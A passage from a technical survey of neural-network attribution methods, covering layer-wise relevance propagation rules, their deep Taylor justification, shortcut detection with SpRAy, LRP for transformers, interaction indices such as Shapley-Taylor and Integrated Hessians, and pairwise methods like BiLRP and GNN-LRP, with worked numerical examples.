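where wij⁻ is the weight if it is negative and 0 otherwise. If the weight is positive, the pixel's contribution grows with its distance from the lowest value. If the weight is negative, it grows with the distance from the highest value, so a dark pixel can receive relevance for not being bright.

There are two reasons to use the gamma rule in the convolutional layers closer to the input. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* considers it robust there because it favours positive contributions over negative ones. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) adds that these layers are close to the map that people will see, which should be smooth. This second reason concerns how readable the map is, not what the network used. Sarpong and Commey assign the gamma rule to the upper layers instead, but the two applications above follow the more common order.

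The choice of rules can greatly change a heatmap. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* describes a VGG-16 network trained to sort 26,580 photographs of faces into eight age groups. With the epsilon rule in every layer, the relevance scores changed sign so often from pixel to pixel that the maps were hard to interpret. With different rules in different layers, the maps showed baldness as evidence for both the youngest group (0 to 2) and the oldest (60 and over), and against the group aged 25 to 32.

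This finding makes sense, and the paper recommends trying different settings. But doing so risks confirming expectations, just as tuning LIME's kernel width does. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* describes the need to tune and mix rules for each dataset as the main problem with these variants.

### The deep Taylor justification

Deep Taylor decomposition gives the rules a common mathematical basis. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point as its value there plus a term for each input, which is the gradient for that input times the input's difference from its reference value. If the function is zero at the reference point, only these terms remain, and each can serve as its input's score. Deep Taylor decomposition expands each neuron separately because a single expansion of the whole network would be a poor approximation.

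In the example, the relevance of h2 is 2·h2, which equals 2·(x1 − x2) when h2 is active. This is zero wherever x1 equals x2, so there are many possible reference points. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* proves that each value of γ corresponds to a particular way of choosing the reference point.

| Rule | Reference point for h2 | Change in x1 | Change in x2 | Passed on by h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
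| Basic | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 and −2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 and −0.67 |
| Positive-only | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 and 0 |

The basic rule compares the input with a reference point where all inputs are zero. The positive-only rule uses a reference point found by lowering x1 until h2 reaches zero while keeping x2 fixed, so x2 gets a score of zero. This point is closer to the input (2, 1), and Taylor approximations are generally more accurate over short distances.

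The framework shows that the rules are not arbitrary, but it justifies all of them and so does not determine which one is right. It also relies on an approximation. A neuron's relevance in a deep network depends on all the layers above it, and the proof for the gamma rule replaces this dependence with the neuron's output times a constant. Each neuron can also have its own reference point, so the finished heatmap may not correspond to any single baseline image.

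### The equivalence with gradient times input

The gradient of F at (2, 1) is 3 for x1 and −1 for x2, so multiplying it by the input gives 6 and −1, the same scores as the basic rule. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* proves that the two methods agree for every ReLU network without biases if all layers use the basic rule. This is because each neuron's relevance can be written as its output times a factor, and when the basic rule passes relevance down a layer, it transforms these factors exactly as the chain rule transforms gradients.

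In such networks, the basic rule is therefore a slower way to compute gradient times input, a simple method with noisy maps. According to Sarpong and Commey, the epsilon rule also gives gradient times input as ε becomes negligible, provided that the network has only ReLUs and no biases, every layer uses the same rule, and the baseline is zero. The usual reply is that nobody should use the same rule in every layer. The gamma and positive-only rules give different scores, as the example shows, so the equivalence doesn't count against them. But their scores lack the clear meaning that gradient times input has.

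A related dispute is whether two networks that always produce the same output receive the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and argued in 2017 that LRP lacks it. Their example compares these two functions:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The functions f and g are equal for every input. At (3, 1) both give 1, but the LRP scores were 1.5 and −0.5 for f, and 2 and −1 for g. In their survey, however, Sarpong and Commey write that LRP has the property for the standard rules on certain architectures.

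The disagreement comes from how the biases are treated. The scores that Sundararajan and colleagues report result from leaving the constant −1 out of the denominator zk. If it stays in, as in the basic rule above, both networks get scores of 3 and −1, which again equal gradient times input. These scores don't satisfy completeness, because they add up to 2 while the output is 1, and the constant absorbs the difference.

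The positive-only rule fails even without biases. For inputs that are never negative, such as pixel brightness, a network that computes ReLU(x1) and one that computes ReLU(ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2)) both always output x1. At (1, 1), the rule gives the inputs scores of 1 and 0 in the first network but 0.5 and 0.5 in the second, so half the credit there goes to x2, which has no effect on the output. Sundararajan and colleagues are therefore right about this rule.

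### Lost information about later layers and classes

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) raise a more serious objection to positive-only rules. They prove that as relevance passes down through more layers, its pattern depends less on the layers near the output. Deng and colleagues write LRP as a product of matrices, one per layer, which makes the argument easy to follow. With a positive-only rule, these matrices have no negative entries, so each layer averages the relevance it receives.

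Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. One class starts with all its relevance on the left neuron and another with all of it on the right. After one layer, the left neuron has 60% of the relevance for the first class and 40% for the second. After two layers it has 52% and 48%, and after three 50.4% and 49.6%. The maps for the two classes soon look the same. If some of these shares are negative, the differences can persist or grow.

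Using the epsilon rule near the output partly answers the objection, because it preserves negative contributions in the layers that separate the classes. It doesn't help in the lower layers if a long series of them still uses a positive-only rule. In a convolutional network, each neuron passes relevance only to its own patch of the image, so a map can still highlight different places for different classes, but the fine pattern within each place may be much the same for every class.

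Weak class discrimination is another common complaint about LRP. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) write in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* that LRP's maps are detailed but don't distinguish between classes. Two contrastive variants, CLRP and SGLRP, change only the relevance at the output layer. They give the target class positive relevance and the other classes negative relevance, so evidence that the classes share tends to cancel.

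In the example network, suppose a rival class has the score h1. The positive-only scores for x1 and x2 are 4 and 1 for the original class, and 2 and 1 for the rival. Subtracting the rival's scores from the original's leaves 2 for x1 and 0 for x2. The positive score of x2 cancels because it came entirely from h1, which supports both classes equally.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the contrastive variants remove too much, sometimes the entire object. If two breeds of dog share most of their features, little of the dog may remain. The result fairly explains why the network chose one breed over the other, but is misleading about what it used to recognise a dog. Qiu and colleagues also find that LRP itself has low faithfulness, but they used the positive-only rule in every layer except the first, so this finding applies mainly to that version.

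*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* describes another solution, which changes the target score to the log odds of the class. The method rewrites the log odds as an extra network layer that compares the class with its competitors, and LRP starts from that layer. In a picture with a passenger car and a locomotive, both had positive relevance for "passenger car" when the target was the ordinary class score. With the log odds as the target, the locomotive's relevance became negative, because it is evidence for another class.

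### From single heatmaps to a model's strategies

Heatmaps can show that a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Bach and colleagues noticed that one classifier seemed to use blue sky as evidence for aeroplanes, and that another, trained to find cats, responded to fur-like textures in wood and plaster. But looking through thousands of heatmaps for such cases is slow, and a person may miss a pattern that occurs in only some of them.

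*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) automated part of this search. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. The researchers studied a classifier for PASCAL VOC photographs that used Fisher vectors, which predate deep learning. It recognised horses about as well as a deep network, but LRP heatmaps showed that it often relied on a line of text naming the photograph's source, which appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures.

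The researchers confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits provide much stronger evidence than a heatmap alone because they test the explanation directly on the model. The held-out test photographs had the same tags, so the classifier's accuracy did not reveal that it relied on them.

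Their method for finding such cases is spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink or blur the heatmaps and put them on a common scale, so that small differences don't matter.
3. Group similar heatmaps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Look at a few examples from each group to see what strategy they have in common.

SpRAy found separate groups of horse images in which the classifier relied on the horse and rider, on the source tag in portrait or landscape images, and on hurdles and other surroundings. This turns local explanations into a global description of the model. Averaging the heatmaps would have blurred these strategies together. Because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, it is well suited to finding a tag that is always in the same corner but could miss one that moves around. A person also has to decide whether a group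 represents a fault, since hurdles are not part of a horse but often appear with one.

SpRAy works with any attribution method, but it needs a heatmap for every image, which favours fast methods. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* measured 204 LRP explanations per second on VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for a smoothed version of integrated gradients and 2.4 for a method that covers one patch at a time. The paper also describes a simpler way to get global explanations, by adding up relevance over groups of cases and features. These totals keep their signs, unlike the averages of absolute scores common with SHAP.

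Concept relevance propagation (CRP), introduced by Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues in 2023, explains what the network detects in a highlighted region. During the backward pass, CRP keeps the relevance of one chosen neuron or feature map in a hidden layer and sets the rest of that layer to zero. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the image contributed to the prediction through this component. To work out what the component detects, the user looks at other images in which it had high relevance.

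The table for the basic rule contains the CRP result for the small network. Input x1 scores 2 through h1 and 4 through h2, while x2 scores 1 through h1 and −2 through h2. These add up to the ordinary scores of 6 and −1, and they show that x2 supports the output through h1 but opposes it through h2. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) object that such methods only specify a procedure and don't guarantee that scores from different layers are comparable. They propose a definition of relevance for any set of neurons or path through the network.

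### LRP for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain steps that the rules above don't cover. In an attention step, the network computes a weight for each token from the input and multiplies it by values that also depend on the input. The basic rule assumes that one factor is a fixed weight, so it doesn't specify how to divide relevance between two factors that both vary.

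LRP can treat the attention weights as fixed and send all the relevance through the values they multiply. The scores then leave out why the network attended to one token and not another. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For the function from the first section, 2·x1 + x2·x3, this gives the Shapley values of 2, 0.5 and 0.5.

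With three factors, the relevance scores depend on the order of multiplication. Suppose that x1, x2 and x3 are all 1. If a network multiplies x1 by x2 and then the result by x3, equal division gives scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If it multiplies x2 by x3 first, the scores are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Both orders compute the same function, so equal functions can again get unequal scores.

AttnLRP does not strictly conserve relevance, because its rule for the softmax inside attention lets a constant term absorb some of it, much as a bias does. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) acknowledges this, and uses the method anyway because its scores are more faithful than those of the alternatives. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) instead describes AttnLRP as preserving total relevance from layer to layer.

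*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP with the effect of removing one part of the input at a time. A difference between the two is a reason for caution, but some disagreement would remain even if LRP divided the credit perfectly, because removing one input at a time counts a product twice, as the first section showed.

Most other recent work uses LRP as a tool. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* studies why language models fail on realistic benchmarks. It again uses a contrastive target, the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens, and traces relevance through every layer back to the input tokens. *CRANE* (2026) adds up each neuron's relevance over all the tokens of a text to find neurons that specialise in one language. The work on hallucinations uses relevance scores for individual tokens during generation to keep models that take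 both images and text from making things up.

Each new architecture tends to need its own LRP code. DynamicLRP, from *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), avoids this by working on the record of elementary operations that standard software already keeps for computing gradients. It goes through the record backwards and applies a rule to each operation once that operation has received all its relevance from later operations. If an operation lacks some information it needs, DynamicLRP notes the unfinished step and completes it later. The paper calls the method "model-agnostic" because it isn't tied to one architecture, but it needs full access to the network's internals, so it cannot explain a commercial model that returns only its outputs.

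## Scores for groups of inputs

One score per input cannot show whether inputs affect the output jointly, separately or as substitutes for each other. The three functions below all output 3 at (1, 1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0), and in each function the inputs have Shapley values of 2, 0.5 and 0.5.

| Function | Output without x2 | Joint effect of x2 and x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 + x2·x3 | 2 | 1 |
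| 2·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2·x1 + max(x2, x3) | 3 | −1 |

In the first function, x2 and x3 matter only together. In the second they act independently, and in the third either one is enough. The joint effect is positive when inputs matter only in combination, zero when they act independently, and negative when they duplicate each other.

### Individual and joint effects

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* derives the first section's split into individual and joint (interaction) effects from a Taylor expansion around the baseline. The expansion expresses the output as a sum of terms containing powers and products of the inputs' changes from the baseline. Terms that contain only x2 make up the individual effect of x2. Terms that contain both x2 and x3, but no other input, make up their joint effect.

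The joint effects can also be calculated from masked inputs, without any derivatives. For a pair, the formula is

J(x2, x3) = F(both present) − F(only x2) − F(only x3) + F(neither)

In the running example, F = 2·x1 + x2·x3, the masking formula gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The formula for larger sets is similar, with more terms and alternating signs, and game theorists call the result the Harsanyi dividend. The masking formula is useful because the Taylor expansion doesn't strictly apply to ReLU networks, which have kinks where no derivative exists.

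Joint effects, like single scores, depend on the baseline. The pair has no joint effect with the first section's alternative baseline of (0, 1, 0).

### How fourteen methods share out the joint effects

The fourteen methods in the paper give different weights to the individual and joint effects. LIME is not among them.

| Method | What an input receives from a joint effect |
|---|---|
| Removing one input at a time | The full effect, for every member of the set |
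| Shapley value | An equal share |
| Integrated gradients | A share proportional to the input's exponent in each term |
| LRP, epsilon rule | Nothing |
| Grad-CAM | Nothing |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | An unequal share, sometimes from sets it does not belong to |

The table lists "nothing" for the epsilon rule and Grad-CAM because the proofs treat both as replacing the network with a linear model, which has no joint effects to share out. For Grad-CAM, the inputs of that model are the values in the last convolutional layer, and the result holds before the final ReLU. But the linear model's slopes are calculated at the actual input, so they already depend on the other inputs. In the running example, the slope for x2 equals x3, so gradient times input (which the epsilon rule matches in simple ReLU networks) gives x2 and x3 a score of 1 each. Both scores come entirely from the product of x2 and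 x3, since neither input has an individual effect.

Under the alpha-beta rule, an input with a positive contribution can receive part of a joint effect among inputs with negative contributions, even though it is not involved in that effect.

The paper proposes three principles for a fair division. The effect of a single input should go entirely to that input, a joint effect should go only to the inputs involved, and the shares of a joint effect should add up to the whole. Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy all three. Removing one input at a time fails the third because it double-counts joint effects. The principles still allow different divisions. For x1²·x2, the Shapley value splits the effect equally between the two inputs, while integrated gradients splits it unequally.

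### Three interaction indices

Joint attribution avoids the division by giving the set its own score. For a pair i and j, most methods start from the extra output that the two provide together when the inputs in some set S are already present:

Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

If S is empty, this is the pair's joint effect. For other sets, it also includes interactions that involve members of S, so an index needs a rule for averaging over the possible sets.

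The Shapley interaction index treats i and j as one player, puts all players in a random order and averages Δ over the sets that come before the pair. Single inputs keep their Shapley values. In the running example, the scores are 2, 0.5 and 0.5 for the inputs and 1 for the pair of x2 and x3. They add up to 4 because the credit for the product is counted in both the single scores and the pair's score. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that this index satisfies the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms but not completeness when it scores sets of more than one input. It also satisfies a recursive axiom, which says that the score of a pair equals the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus its value when j is always absent.

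*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines an index that restores completeness. The user chooses an order k, the size of the largest set that gets a score. Each smaller set receives only its own joint effect (or individual effect, for a single input). Sets of size k also receive shares of the effects of larger sets. With k = 1, the index is the ordinary Shapley value. With k = 2, the running example gives 2 to x1, 0 to x2, 0 to x3 and 1 to the pair of x2 and x3.

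Faith-Shap instead extends KernelSHAP's regression. It adds a coefficient for every set of inputs up to the chosen size and finds the coefficients that best reproduce the model's masked outputs. It also preserves completeness. The running example has no interaction larger than a pair, so the fit is exact and the scores match those of Shapley-Taylor.

The indices differ when the model contains interactions among more inputs than the order of the explanation. For the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the scores for single inputs and pairs are as follows.

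| Index | Each input | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Shapley-Taylor gives each individual input a score of zero, which is correct because no input changes the output on its own. Faith-Shap gives each one a negative score, even though none of them ever lowers the output, because those scores best fit the outputs obtained when inputs are masked.

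Dhamdhere and colleagues also criticise the Shapley interaction index for its results on majority votes. With three voters, the output is 1 if at least two are present, yet the index gives every pair a score of 0. Two voters complement each other when the third is absent (Δ = 1) and duplicate each other when the third is present (Δ = −1), and the index weights these cases equally, so they cancel out. Faith-Shap also gives each pair 0. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3, but only because it puts twice as much weight on the case where the third voter is absent, which is closer to the baseline. The Shapley-Taylor scores are easier to interpret, but they don't show the duplication.

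### Integrated gradients and Integrated Hessians

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no masks, because it averages the gradient along the line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

ai = (xi − xi′) · ∫ ∂F/∂xi at x′ + t·(x − x′) dt, for t from 0 to 1

In practice, a sum over perhaps 50 to 100 points replaces the integral. The scores satisfy completeness because the gradient times each short step equals the change in output over that step, and these changes add up to the total change.

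Averaging the gradient also fixes the problem of flat regions. For the first section's example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1, the full change in output. The path doesn't have to be a straight line, and Sarpong and Commey mention alternatives such as a path through blurred versions of an image.

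In the running example, the points on the line are (t, t, t) and the gradient there is (2, t, t). The average gradient is (2, 0.5, 0.5), which gives the same scores as the Shapley value.

Integrated Hessians, published by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee in 2021, applies integrated gradients twice. The first application gives x2 a score of x2·x3/2. This score is a function of the inputs, so the second application can divide it between x2 and x3, giving 0.25 to each. Repeating this for every input produces a table of pairwise scores.

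| Score of | Due to x1 | Due to x2 | Due to x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Integrated Hessians gives the pair of x2 and x3 a total of 0.5 across two cells, and assigns 0.25 each to x2 and x3 on the diagonal. Shapley-Taylor gives the pair 1 and each of the two inputs 0. Both sets of scores add up to the output change of 3. Shapley-Taylor splits this change into an individual effect of 2 and a joint effect of 1. In Integrated Hessians, each row adds up to an integrated gradients score, and those scores add up to the output change.

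x2 does nothing unless x3 is present, so its score of 0.25 on the diagonal can mislead readers into thinking it has an effect by itself. Shapley-Taylor shows more clearly what the pair adds, while Integrated Hessians suits inputs that vary continuously and have no natural "absent" state. Integrated Hessians also needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. The method therefore replaces each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve, so the scores describe a slightly different network.

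*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) generalises this approach by treating attribution as an operation that can be repeated any number of times. A third application gives scores for triples, and summing the scores over one index always recovers the scores of the order below. Triples matter because pair scores cannot distinguish the product of three inputs from a sum of their three pairwise products, since every pair interacts in both.

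They tested the theory on data from a known formula with eight inputs:

3·x1·x2·x3 + x4 + x5 + x5·x6 + x6·x7·x8

The method recovered the right pairs and triples of inputs from a Gaussian process (a flexible statistical model) trained on 500 noisy samples. This confirms that it works on a small, smooth model, but does not show whether it works on deep networks.

### A test on logical relations

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested fourteen attribution methods on a harder kind of interaction, using 21 small datasets they built in which AND, OR and XOR rules determine the class. XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true.

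Scores for single inputs can fail completely on XOR. With two inputs, XOR outputs 0 at both (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Both inputs get a Shapley value of 0, even though changing either one would change the output. Shapley-Taylor gives each input a score of 1 and the pair a score of −2, which describes XOR exactly.

The researchers trained small convolutional networks and transformers, and their main analysis used only the models with perfect accuracy. Most datasets included inputs that never affect the class. For each case, the researchers checked whether any input needed for the answer scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant input.

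| Method | Cases with such an error, averaged over classes |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26.4% |
| KernelSHAP | 45.2% |
| LRP (basic version in the study) | 46.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 46.5% |
| SHAP-IQ | 51.9% |

Every method performed poorly on XOR. SHAP-IQ, which estimates Shapley interactions, had one of the highest error rates, but this isn't evidence against joint scores themselves, because the researchers reduced its pair scores to one number per input to compare it with the other methods. They took the largest score in each row, which discards the information about pairs.

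Schwenke and Atzmueller also averaged the scores over each dataset and used them as weights in a simple classifier meant to reproduce the network's predictions. For all fourteen methods, weights for pairs of input values worked better than weights for single values. With KernelSHAP, agreement with the network rose from 51.1% to 67.0%. They see this as a practical advantage of second-order (pair) scores. But KernelSHAP doesn't score pairs, so they copied its single scores into a table of pairs. The gain must therefore come largely from recording which values occur together. SHAP-IQ, which does score pairs, reached only 60.5%.

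Schwenke and Atzmueller expect XOR to be rare in photographs and text, where the presence of one object seldom rules out another. If they are right, single scores will fail less often on real data than in this test.

### Joint scores for images

Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, look for interacting groups of individual pixel values. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the image into regions with Segment Anything and start from the value with the highest integrated gradients score in a region.
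2. Compute the second derivatives of the class score with respect to this value and every other one, and add those above a threshold to the set.
3. Repeat from the newly added values until the set reaches a limit (2,000 values for ImageNet), then build further sets in other regions, up to five in total.
4. Score each set by how steeply the output changes when its members move together from the baseline towards the input, averaged along the line and summed over random subsets.

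The threshold in step 2 accepts only positive second derivatives, so the method looks for values that reinforce each other and can miss those that duplicate each other, like the eye and the mouth in the first section. Step 4 takes absolute values, so a set that lowers the class score also gets a positive score. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that the scores never add up to more than the change in output, but taking absolute values can make the sum larger than that change. For example, the output of x1·x2 − x3 is 0 at both (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), but the pair of x1 and x2 gets a positive score.

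The researchers tested H-Sets on ImageNet and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, with four networks and 1,000 correctly classified images. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates based on neighbouring pixels and measured how much accuracy fell. A higher number means that accuracy fell more, and so the explanation was more faithful.

| Images and network | Integrated gradients | H-Sets, random starting points | H-Sets |
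|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| CUB, VGG-16 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| CUB, ResNet-101 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

H-Sets had the best score in all eight combinations of dataset and network, even when compared with other methods that score groups. But its lead over integrated gradients on the bird photographs was only 0.02 to 0.05. When it used random starting points, it fell behind integrated gradients on three of the four networks for that dataset. Much of its success therefore depends on the single-variable scores used to choose the starting points. It also took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with less than 0.3 seconds for integrated gradients, and it doesn't yet work on vision transformers.

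*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) applies joint scoring to object detectors, which are networks that draw a box around each object and name it. The target score combines how much the new box overlaps the original one with how similar their class probabilities are. The method, VX-CODE, starts from an empty image and repeatedly adds the patch, or the group of two or three patches, that raises this score most. It can also start from the full image and delete patches. Each choice takes account of the patches already chosen, so a patch that only duplicates them adds little and is chosen later.

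In one experiment, the researchers trained a detector on pictures, 70% of which had a square marker near the object. For an aeroplane, VX-CODE highlighted both the aeroplane and the marker. Two earlier methods, Grad-CAM++ and D-RISE, highlighted only the marker, and a third highlighted almost the whole bounding box.

They also measured how quickly the detection recovered as they added patches in order of importance. On 1,000 detections by DETR, a transformer-based detector, the area under this curve was 0.904 for VX-CODE with single patches, 0.909 with groups of three and 0.871 for the best earlier method. This test favours VX-CODE because VX-CODE picks patches by almost the same criterion. The small difference between 0.904 and 0.909 suggests that searching for groups adds little when each choice already depends on the previous ones.

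### The number of sets

A 224 by 224 pixel image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and a 1,000-token prompt has 499,500 pairs of tokens and about 166 million triples. Calculating the exact Shapley interaction for even one pair requires averaging over every subset of the remaining inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional input.

The simplest remedy is to use larger units. A grid of 14 by 14 cells has only 19,110 pairs, although the scores then leave out interactions inside a cell. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest sampling random orders, as for ordinary Shapley values. In their text experiments, they instead used integrated gradients to select a few influential words and calculated the interactions among those. This selection can miss the inputs that need joint scores, since both inputs of an XOR can score zero individually.

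To save time, VX-CODE considers only the 30 patches that look best individually when it adds two at a time, and it stops searching for pairs once it has ranked a tenth of the image. In a test on 50 detections, these limits reduced the time per detection from 768 to 96 seconds with almost no change in the scores.

Other methods rely on most joint effects being close to zero. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues showed in 2024 how to recover the few large ones from a limited number of masks, provided that each involves only a few inputs. SPEX, a 2025 successor for language models, handles about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial models. ProxySPEX, from the same year, trains decision trees to predict the model's outputs on masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. It needs about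 a tenth as many runs of the language model as SPEX. Both would do badly on a model whose output depends on many small interactions.

### Reading joint scores

A complete table of pair scores is hard to read. Twenty inputs have 190 pairs, and including triples adds 1,140 scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore treat the order (the largest group size scored) as a compromise, because a higher order separates the effects better but makes the explanation longer.

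Another way to shorten the explanation is to show only the strongest interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this for a network that rates film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction between "won't" and "disappointed" accounted for 78% of the change in output. In another review, the "A" before "crisp" strengthened the effect of "crisp", though "A" had almost no effect by itself. According to the researchers, the network was responding to "crisp" being at the start of the review. Scores for single words would have shown that these words mattered, but not that one changed the effect of the other.

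Butler and colleagues draw the pair scores as a graph, with a node for each input and a thicker line for a stronger interaction. They compared three houses whose prices a model had estimated from six features. The scores for single features differed from house to house, but the graphs were similar, with the distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and the latitude interacting. A graph works well for six features but would be unreadable for thousands of pixels.

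For images, H-Sets combines its sets into one ordinary heatmap. This is easy to look at, but it doesn't show which highlighted pixels belong to the same set.

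## Joint relevance computed with LRP

Relevance can be joint in two senses. The previous section described the first, in which a method gives one score to a set of inputs that act together. In the second, a method scores a chain of neurons, one per layer, through which LRP passes relevance. Researchers call such a chain a walk.

The two-layer network from the LRP section shows the difference. It computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and F = h1 + 2·h2, and its output at (2, 1) is 5. Under the basic rule, relevance reaches the inputs by four walks. x1 receives 2 and x2 receives 1 through h1, and they receive 4 and −2 through h2. Each walk contains only one input, so no walk score describes x1 and x2 as a pair. The masking formula gives their joint effect as 5 − 6 − 1 + 0 = −2. The walk from x2 through h2 also scores −2, because x2 can lower h2 only if x1 has raised it, but that score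 is assigned to x2 alone.

Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller co-authored the papers on all the methods below, so most of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers in Berlin.

### BiLRP and pairs of matching features

Some networks compare two inputs instead of classifying one. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the similarity score is the dot product of the two lists: the sum of the products of matching entries. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced BiLRP, which divides this score among pairs of features, one from each input:

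1. Run LRP separately on every entry of both embeddings.
2. For each pair of features, multiply their scores for the same entry.
3. Add up these products over all entries.

Suppose the hidden layer of the small network is the embedding. The inputs (2, 1) and (3, 1) have embeddings (3, 1) and (4, 2), so their similarity is 12 + 2 = 14. For the first input, LRP passes down 2 and 1 from h1, and 2 and −1 from h2. For the second, it passes down 3 and 1 from h1, and 3 and −1 from h2. The pair scores are as follows.

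| | x1 of second input | x2 of second input |
|---|---|---|
| x1 of first input | 12 | 0 |
| x2 of first input | 0 | 2 |

The scores add up to the similarity score of 14. Eberle and colleagues prove that this equality holds for every ReLU network without biases. With the basic rule, BiLRP gives the same result as multiplying second derivatives by the inputs, which is a special case of Integrated Hessians. The gamma rule gives less noisy scores. BiLRP needs one LRP run per embedding entry for each input, so for VGG-16 Eberle and colleagues first compressed the embedding to 100 entries with a random projection.

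"Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models" tests BiLRP on a network that counts the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, where the correct pairs are known. BiLRP identified these pairs more accurately than three simpler methods, including one based on second derivatives. Its advantage over that method depends on a well-chosen value of the LRP parameter γ, and users seldom have known correct pairs to tune γ with.

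BiLRP revealed matches between photographs that a person might not expect. In one pair, each showing a large animal, VGG-16's similarity score came mainly from a small white calf at the side of one picture. In pictures of faces, the last layer before the classifier matched only a few features, such as the eyes or nose, while an earlier layer matched many more. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the last layer had become too specialised to identify people. They trained simple classifiers on each layer to tell 605 people apart, which were 62% accurate with the earlier layer and 19% with the last.

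In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, which produces embeddings of medical images. For pairs of chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients, the similarity came from text-like markings on the scans. A COVID-19 classifier built on these embeddings had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but in the more varied of its two data sources it wrongly flagged 40% of the scans without COVID-19. BiLRP also indicated that CLIP, a general-purpose image network, matched garbage trucks by a logo. Adding a logo to every truck picture lowered the accuracy of a classifier using CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%, which supports this explanation.

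BiLRP began with images, but according to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), researchers have since applied it to text encoders.

### GNN-LRP and walks through a graph

A graph neural network takes as input a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each layer updates every node's numbers using those of its neighbours. The same nodes recur in every layer, so a walk through the layers can pass through several of them. The relevance of such a walk is joint in both senses. For example, when the nodes are the words of a sentence, a walk from "didn't" to "like" is both a chain of neurons and a pair of inputs.

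*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduced GNN-LRP to score walks through a graph. For each walk, GNN-LRP runs LRP backwards from the output and keeps only the relevance that passes through the walk's node in each layer. The scores of all walks that start at an input node add up to that node's ordinary LRP score.

In one film review, GNN-LRP gave a negative score to "boring pictures" and a positive one to "the best movies". A simpler model that ignored the links between words counted "like" as positive even though "didn't" came before it.

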